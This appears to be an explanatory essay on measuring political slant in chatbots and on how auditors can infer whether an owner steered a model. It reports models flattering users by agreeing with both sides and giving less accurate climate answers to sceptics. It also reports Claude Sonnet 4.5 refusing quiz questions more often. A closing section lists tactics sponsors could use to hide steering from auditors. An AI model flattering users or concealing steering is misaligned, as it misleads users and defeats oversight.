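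Some of the Post's questions were odd tests of partisanship. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, which the scoring counted as balance. Most American conservatives wouldn't recognise conquest for resources as their position, so answering no without arguing the other side isn't a sign of left-wing slant.

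The Post's scoring can also miss a slant, because it would mark a model as balanced if the model presented both sides every time but always recommended the left-wing policy. The same critic had other models check answers for a preference between the two sides. They rated about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions as favouring the left at least somewhat, compared with about 30% of Claude's.

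So the 80% figure doesn't describe what ChatGPT's users normally see, but the criticism doesn't refute the direction of the lean or the gap between OpenAI's model and Claude. The researchers who wrote the questions had earlier shown a range of models' answers to 10,000 Americans, who overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and more trusted.

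### The Brookings comparison

Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types. When a chatbot refused to choose, the researchers repeated the instruction up to five times. They asked each question three times and used the most common answer.

Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but the Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings attributes the move to fine-tuning, although The New York Times had produced a similar shift by changing only the system prompt. Brookings found no meaningful shift toward conservative answers among the other mainstream chatbots after the change of government in Washington. This finding is more reliable than any single score because Brookings used the same wording as the earlier test.

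However, the finding doesn't cover every chatbot. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave an answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more often, and some of its responses included a statement that it was choosing at random because the researchers insisted. A quiz can show that such an update made a model refuse more often, but not whether it moved the model left or right.

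Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, shows how much the method can matter. In the Brookings test, it gave conservative answers to almost every question and was the most right-wing of the seven. In the Post's test, it made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed Arya between the tests, and the Post supplied its own system prompt, which may have replaced instructions that made Arya conservative. But the tests also differed in format, with Brookings asking Arya to choose from a list and the Post asking it to write an answer.

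### Four baselines for one answer

Even a perfect test would need a definition of "no slant", and at least four are in use.

One baseline is the midpoint between the main parties. Others are the average opinion of some population, expert consensus, and equal treatment of mirrored requests, which Anthropic's test uses. The zero point of the Political Compass comes from the statements and weights its makers chose, not from any of these baselines.

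In an invented example, a user asks a model, "Shouldn't America raise taxes on the wealthy?" The model replies, "Yes. It would bring in more revenue, and it would do no harm to growth." An auditor rates the reply −4 on a scale from −10 (raise the tax sharply) to +10 (cut it sharply). Suppose that the Democrats are at −7 on this scale, the Republicans at +7 and the average American at −4, and that most economists accept the claim about revenue but dispute the one about growth. When another user asks, "Shouldn't America cut taxes on the wealthy?", the model gives an equally firm and detailed yes.

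| Baseline | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | −4 against 0 | Slanted to the left |
| Opinion of the population | −4 against −4 | No slant |
| Expert consensus | One of two factual claims holds up | Partly wrong |
| Equal treatment | Equal firmness and detail | No slant, though it told two users opposite things |

The party midpoint is easy to understand, but it moves whenever a party does. If the Republicans went from +7 to +9, the midpoint would move from 0 to +1, and the same answer would look more left-wing even though the model had not changed. This can make political drift hard to interpret.

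A population baseline depends on whose opinions count. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both gave answers against the death penalty in the Post's test, and Schaul notes, citing Gallup, that most Americans have supported it for decades. Those answers lean left of American opinion, but they would be ordinary in a country where most people oppose the death penalty. A population baseline can also mislead on factual questions, because the majority can be wrong.

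Expert consensus, where it exists, is the right baseline for facts. An auditor can use it to show that the claim about growth was too confident, but not to settle whether the rich ought to pay more, because experts who answer that question are expressing their own values.

Equal treatment is attractive to developers because it doesn't require them to find a political centre. But it can reward flattery, as the tax example shows, and it fails when one request in a pair rests on a false claim, as when two requests name different winners of the 2020 election.

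### Truth against balance

A developer might hope to avoid the choice by training a model to be truthful and accepting whatever politics result. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during post-training.

Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and everyday facts. The collections contained very little about politics, and the researchers removed what they found. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left.

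The reward models strongly preferred left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but they preferred right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the bias arose merely because true statements and left-leaning ones shared a writing style. Style might explain the result for one of the four collections, but it didn't explain most of the bias. They couldn't identify the cause.

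The experiment doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. Most of the paired statements were opinions written by GPT-3.5, and a high score from a reward model doesn't establish that a statement is true. The reward models may have learned associations from their pretraining text, for example between scientific language and the political views of people who use it. They were also small by today's standards, and the researchers didn't use them to train a chatbot, so the effect on a finished product is unknown.

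*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no training method could remove political slant entirely. A model has to take some kind of position on any political topic, and even refusing to answer can help one side. The training text and the people who rate answers add their own biases. Evaluating neutrality is often impossible too, because the evaluator needs a neutral standard.

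But developers can approximate neutrality, according to the same paper. Brookings lists several ways to do this from related work at Stanford: a model can decline a question, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or label an answer as not neutral. Each requires a judgement, such as which viewpoints are reasonable. Gemini's argument for conquering territory shows what a model produces when the standard for a reasonable viewpoint is very low.

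### How both sides can claim a correction

People with opposite aims can both cite these results when they argue about whether an edit is a correction. An owner who wants a model to move right can cite Fulay and colleagues as evidence that training adds a left-wing tilt, and say that the edit removes it. An opponent can cite the same experiment as evidence that truthful models lean left, and say that the edit makes the model less truthful. Neither conclusion follows, because the experiment doesn't show whether any particular answer was true.

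Owners can also choose a baseline that makes an edit look like a correction. Suppose the owner has the tax answer changed from −4 to 0, where 0 is the midpoint between the parties and −4 is the position of public opinion. The edit removes a four-point left-wing slant measured from the midpoint, but creates a four-point right-wing slant measured from public opinion. Both calculations are correct, and the answer's claim about growth may be as wrong as it was before the edit.

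An outsider can still check whether the developer chose its baseline before the complaint, and whether it uses the same one when the result is inconvenient. Suppose a company moves its model's answer on the death penalty to the right because most Americans support capital punishment. By the same reasoning, it should leave the tax answer at −4, where the average American in the example stands. If it uses public opinion for the death penalty and the party midpoint for taxes, it has chosen for each question the baseline that moves the answer to the right.

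## Can a change in behaviour reveal who wanted it, and why?

An auditor who catches a company switching baselines to suit itself has some reason to suspect steering, but still doesn't know which layer of the system changed, who decided to change it, or why. The evidence for each can be very different. In February 2025, for example, users could read the line in Grok's system prompt that protected Musk and Trump, but they had only the word of xAI's cofounder, as reported by Nolan, about who had added it and why.

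### Which layer changed

Usually outsiders can't read the instruction and have only the answers. Camargo gives a short proof that the answers can't identify the layer. For a given prompt, let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to the word w, and Q(w) the probability that users observe after the change. Software that sits between the model and the user can multiply each original probability by Q(w)/P(w):

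P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

In the earlier formula for adjusting word probabilities, this means setting the score to s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w)/P(w)). The software then produces exactly the new pattern of answers from the old weights. The company could instead have retrained the model to produce Q without any adjustment. The two systems have the same probability of giving each answer, so nobody can tell them apart by asking more questions.

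Suppose a model describing a crowd outside a parliament used to write "protesters" 80% of the time and "rioters" 20%, and now writes each half the time. The company may have retrained the model, or it may have kept the weights and multiplied the probability of "protesters" by 0.625 (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5) and the probability of "rioters" by 2.5 (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5).

The proof requires the original model to give every word in the new pattern some probability, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. This condition is easy to meet, since language models give almost every word at least a tiny probability. In practice, it is harder for the software to find the right multiplier for every word in every context. To imitate a retrained model throughout a long answer, it might have to run that model in the background. Real changes outside the weights are often cruder and leave clues, such as a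 filter's stock messages, so an auditor can often make a good guess from the answers but can't be certain.

An auditor can learn more if the weights are downloadable, by running a reference copy and comparing it with the hosted service. If both reveal their word probabilities, a common way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the copy gives 80% and 20% in the example and the service gives 50% and 50%, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The host is then doing something different, but it could be running other weights rather than adjusting the output. The New York Times used the business version of Grok as a rough reference copy.

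Camargo also proposes a signed record with a separate hash for each layer, such as the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval system and any adjustment of probabilities. If only the prompt's hash changed between Monday and Tuesday, an auditor would know where to look, and the company wouldn't have to publish the prompt. With attestation, the auditor could also confirm that the declared system was the one running. None of this would show whether the declared policy was fair or who had asked for it.

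### Signs of a motive

Outsiders trying to work out who wanted a change rely mostly on circumstantial signs, and each sign has innocent explanations. For example, the innocent explanations for America.gov's refusals included chance and stored answers.

Timing is the most obvious sign. It is strongest when the sponsor announces the change beforehand, as Musk did with Grok's answer about threats to civilisation. Without such an announcement, timing is weaker evidence, because companies revise their systems constantly.

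For example, Politico compared the instructions that Apple's contractor TransPerfect gave its annotators in 2024 with a version from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the later version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines and elections to the list of sensitive subjects. Apple called claims that it had shifted its policy "completely false" but didn't deny the specific edits. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy.

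If 70 updates fall at random over a year, there is a 74% chance that at least one comes in the week after any given event. The timing of Apple's edits is therefore weak evidence of why Apple made them. Their content is more useful, but the evidence is mixed. The deleted sections match the new administration's complaints, but the additions of Kashmir and Crimea to the list look more like routine updates. The new version had more detail on handling questions about Trump, but it didn't change how the model should ultimately treat him.

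News can also change a model's answers without any edit by the developer, and the same news often prompts the sponsor's complaint. The jumps in refusals that AI Watchman recorded, for example, coincided with news events, and Metaxa and Engler say only that such shifts "may be indications" of company policy.

Movement toward the sponsor's stated view is harder to explain as coincidence. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found such a shift between two versions of Grok. It scored answers on abortion from 0 (most opposed) to 10. In February 2026, Grok 3 usually declined to take a position, but under pressure it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals answers closer to the middle, between 3.9 and 4.7. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.6 with moderate ones and 0.8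 with strong ones.

The study notes that this trend fits Musk's public statements but may be a side effect of other training decisions. Some of the averages are also based on few answers, since Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice. A model can also move toward its owner's opinions without anyone ordering it to, as Grok 4 apparently did when it looked up Musk's posts.

An edit made to please a sponsor should also affect the subjects the sponsor cares about more than others. But a general update can affect one subject more by chance, and people who have just read a complaint will look hardest at the subject it mentions. A change that affects many subjects may still be deliberate. People at xAI wrote the July 2025 prompts on purpose, yet in the Times's tests answers shifted on many subjects, and not all in the same direction.

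Mirrored prompts can reveal favouritism toward a commercial sponsor. Camargo suggests asking a chatbot many times to compare brand A with brand B, and then B with A, to see whether one brand wins regardless of the order. The auditor also has to consider that the winner may be the better product. Unequal political treatment can also arise where no sponsor is known to have wanted it. The study of Grok also found that Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of answers to everyone else. Claude didn't adopt the conservatives' views, and there is no sign that anyone asked Anthropic for this pattern.

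A loss of accuracy on settled facts reveals more, because a developer can't defend it as a difference in values. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler said in Scientific American that a new version of Grok promoted fringe arguments that earlier versions hadn't.

Grok 4.3's agreement with the scientific consensus on climate averaged 9.6 out of 10 when it had no information about the user's views, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. The innocent explanation is flattery. A model trained to please users might be less accurate with anyone who holds a false belief. An auditor can check this by testing false beliefs popular on the left and others popular on the right. If the model becomes less accurate only with one side, flattery alone doesn't explain it.

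### Comparing with other subjects and other companies

Researchers have faced a similar problem with television. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) studied American local stations bought by a conglomerate. The stations' coverage moved to the right and shifted from local to national politics, compared with other news programmes in the same markets. Because those programmes had the same news to cover and the same potential viewers, the comparison filters out much of the change that the new owner didn't cause.

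The stations also lost some viewers compared with their rivals, which makes it less likely that the owner was simply giving the audience what it wanted. This doesn't prove a political motive, since sharing national stories among many stations may also save money.

Such a comparison works only if the stations and their rivals would have changed in the same way without the purchase. *Media Consolidation*, a later study of local television news, therefore checks whether the two groups were changing in the same way before it. For a chatbot, this means collecting several rounds of answers from both the suspected model and its rivals before the complaint.

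In an invented example, the owner of an AI company also owns mines, and complains in March that the company's chatbot is unfair to mining. The owner has published opinions on many subjects. An auditor measures how often the chatbot and several rival models agree with those opinions, both on mining and on subjects where the owner has no business interest.

| | Mining, before | Mining, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
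|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's chatbot | 50% | 65% | 50% | 52% |
| Average of rival models | 50% | 53% | 50% | 52% |

The chatbot's agreement with the owner rose by 15 points on mining and 2 on other subjects, an excess of 13. For the rivals the excess was 3 − 2 = 1 point, perhaps because of good news about mine safety. Subtracting it leaves 12 points that neither a general update nor the news explains:

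(15 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 12

Some of the 12 points may be noise, because the calculation combines the errors of all eight figures. If each figure came from 500 independent answers, the result would have a standard error of about 6.3 points, and a gap of 12 would be near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. With 2,000 answers per figure, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. Repeated answers to the same few questions aren't fully independent, so the auditor also needs many different questions.

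The auditor should then check accuracy. Suppose the chatbot was tested on 100 factual questions about mining, covering deaths, fines, pollution levels and the like, and got 80 right before the change. If it now gets 70 right, its answers have moved away from the evidence as well as towards the owner's views, as would be expected from steering. If it still gets 80 right, the change is probably in emphasis or values. If it gets 90 right, the old model may have been unfair to mining, as the owner said, and the change passes the most important of the five tests for a correction.

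Even if the accuracy score rises to 90, the remaining mistakes need checking, because the score doesn't show which side they favour. Suppose 15 of the original 20 mistakes made mining look worse than it is and 5 made it look better. If 5 of each kind remain, the company has removed a bias. If all 10 remaining mistakes make mining look better, the company has fixed every mistake that hurt the owner and introduced 5 new ones that help.

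The result also depends on which rivals the auditor chooses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared refusals by four American and four Chinese models, matching political requests with equally severe nonpolitical harmful requests. The Chinese models' refusals were 18.4 percentage points more tilted toward politics, after subtracting the difference between the two groups on the harmful requests. But about 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least that large. When the researchers left out the two most permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap became −0.9 percentage points. An auditor should therefore name the rivals in advance and report how the result changes when each is left out.

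Rival models are also a bad baseline if the same sponsor is pressing all their developers. If a government persuaded every developer to make its model more favourable to mining, all the models' answers would shift together, and the calculation would subtract the government's influence as if it were the effect of news. One remedy is to add a downloadable model whose weights nobody has changed, connected to the same search tool. Any change in its answers would have to come from the sources or from chance.

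### How far a sign should move an opinion

An auditor who has found 12 unexplained points still needs to know how likely it is that the owner was behind them. That depends partly on how common such steering is. Suppose the auditor expected, before seeing the results, that 20 out of 100 updates like this one would be deliberately steered for the owner. Suppose also that a result like this one appears in 60% of steered updates and 10% of innocent ones. It would then appear in 12 of the 20 steered updates and 8 of the 80 innocent ones. That makes 20 suspicious updates in total, of which 12, or 60%, would be steered.

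The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is under steering

(20/80) × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%

Someone who began with a probability of 5% would end at 24%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 86%. Critics and defenders of a company can therefore accept the same measurements, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree about what happened.

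A change in accuracy can shift the odds again. If a fall in accuracy is three times likelier under steering, it raises the 60% probability of steering to 82%. If a rise is twice as likely under an innocent update, it lowers the 60% to 43%. But an auditor can multiply the figures only when each sign adds new information. Timing and concentration often don't, because a single news story about a mine can both prompt the owner's complaint and change the answers about mining. An auditor who starts with a high probability because the owner promised to change the chatbot also can't count that promise again as evidence.

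The figure of six is the weakest part of the calculation. Any such figure is a judgement, because nobody has a large collection of updates whose motives are known. Stating it at least lets other people see which assumption they disagree with. The 60% is the probability that someone steered the model for the owner's benefit, which an eager employee might have done without being asked.

### Evidence from inside the company

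A developer's records and staff can show directly who wanted a change and why, which outsiders have to infer. The least intrusive of these sources is a public change log. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 users noticed Grok citing the conservative Heritage Foundation and calling the election of more Democrats "detrimental". Lucas Hansen of CivAI could connect this to a particular edit because xAI had published its new prompt, but the published files didn't name who had asked for the edit. To reveal motives, a log would also have to record who requested each change, who approved it and what reason they gave.

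Training instructions can show which answers a company wanted. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes examples from the guide that xAI gave its tutors. In one, Grok answered that racism against white people is possible and added that racism is often systemic. The guide rated this a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". It called another answer, which described America's old "one-drop rule" for racial classification as antiquated and simplistic, "a shining example". These examples are more informative than a slogan about being unbiased because they show how the company applied it.

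Business Insider also spoke to seven current and former employees. Four felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, while a worker with earlier industry experience found the political focus fairly ordinary. Otto Kässi, who has researched data annotation, saw that focus as a way for Grok to stand out from other chatbots. It is therefore unclear from the instructions and testimony how far xAI was following Musk's convictions and how far it was trying to attract customers.

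Sometimes staff reveal a motive that outsiders might not have guessed. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They said that, in a push for popularity, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" and the company loosened its limits on sexual material despite internal warnings. Someone who saw only the looser answers might have attributed them to Musk's dislike of censorship. But former employees can have grudges, and few see every decision. Current employees risk their jobs by talking.

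In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, could reveal messages between an owner and the engineers who made an edit. But discovery is slow, judges can keep the documents confidential, and a settlement usually ends it. Robby Starbuck and Meta settled their lawsuit within four months, and the public learned of no particular edit. Officials can also demand records, but they may be the ones applying the pressure. Missouri's attorney general asked for companies' internal records in the same letters that complained about Trump's ranking.

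Auditors could also get access by contract. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI, White House imposes transparency requirements* explains that under the White House's purchasing guidance, an agency may ask a vendor for its guidelines on how a model should respond to users. Journalists had to obtain this kind of document from xAI's and Apple's contractors or staff. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) adds that vendors closer to the developer should generally have more to provide. The advice to avoid demanding model weights does little to hinder inquiries into motive, because weights don't show who wanted the model changed.

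Companies object that openness would expose trade secrets and help attackers. Chan takes both concerns seriously. Better training methods give a company an advantage over its rivals, and a list of what it monitors could help people get around its filters.

One reply is that a company can show an auditor the full record and publish a redacted version, or publish hashes that prove a record hasn't changed without revealing its contents. A note that an investor asked for an edit on a certain date also reveals very little about how the company trains its models. But Chan concedes that the most significant details, such as how a company generates its training data, may be too sensitive to publish, and that companies could misdescribe what they do. Confidential access also requires an auditor the public trusts, and a government agency is a poor choice when the suspected sponsor is the government.

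### Sponsors who know the tests

A sponsor who knows what auditors look for could try to remove each sign. The sponsor could wait for the next major release to hide the timing, and move in small steps so that the difference between any two versions looks like noise. Changing the model's behaviour on other subjects as well could make the edit look like a general update. The sponsor could also change only the emphasis, to protect accuracy scores. Camargo's example is regulation, which a model can describe in terms of consumer protection or compliance costs without saying anything false.

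A company could also limit a change to certain users, and an average can hide such a change. When the study of Grok's answers on abortion counted refusals as neutral, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, even though they treated liberals very differently.

Each of these tactics has a drawback. A delay leaves the answer the sponsor dislikes in place, perhaps through an election, and an auditor who keeps the original baseline can still see a change made in small steps. Spreading an edit across subjects risks side effects that the sponsor doesn't want. Auditors may detect a change of emphasis by comparing how often each argument appears, and a change for selected users by testing several scripted users separately. A longer, more elaborate plan also involves more employees and leaves more records, so a leak or lawsuit is more likely to expose it.
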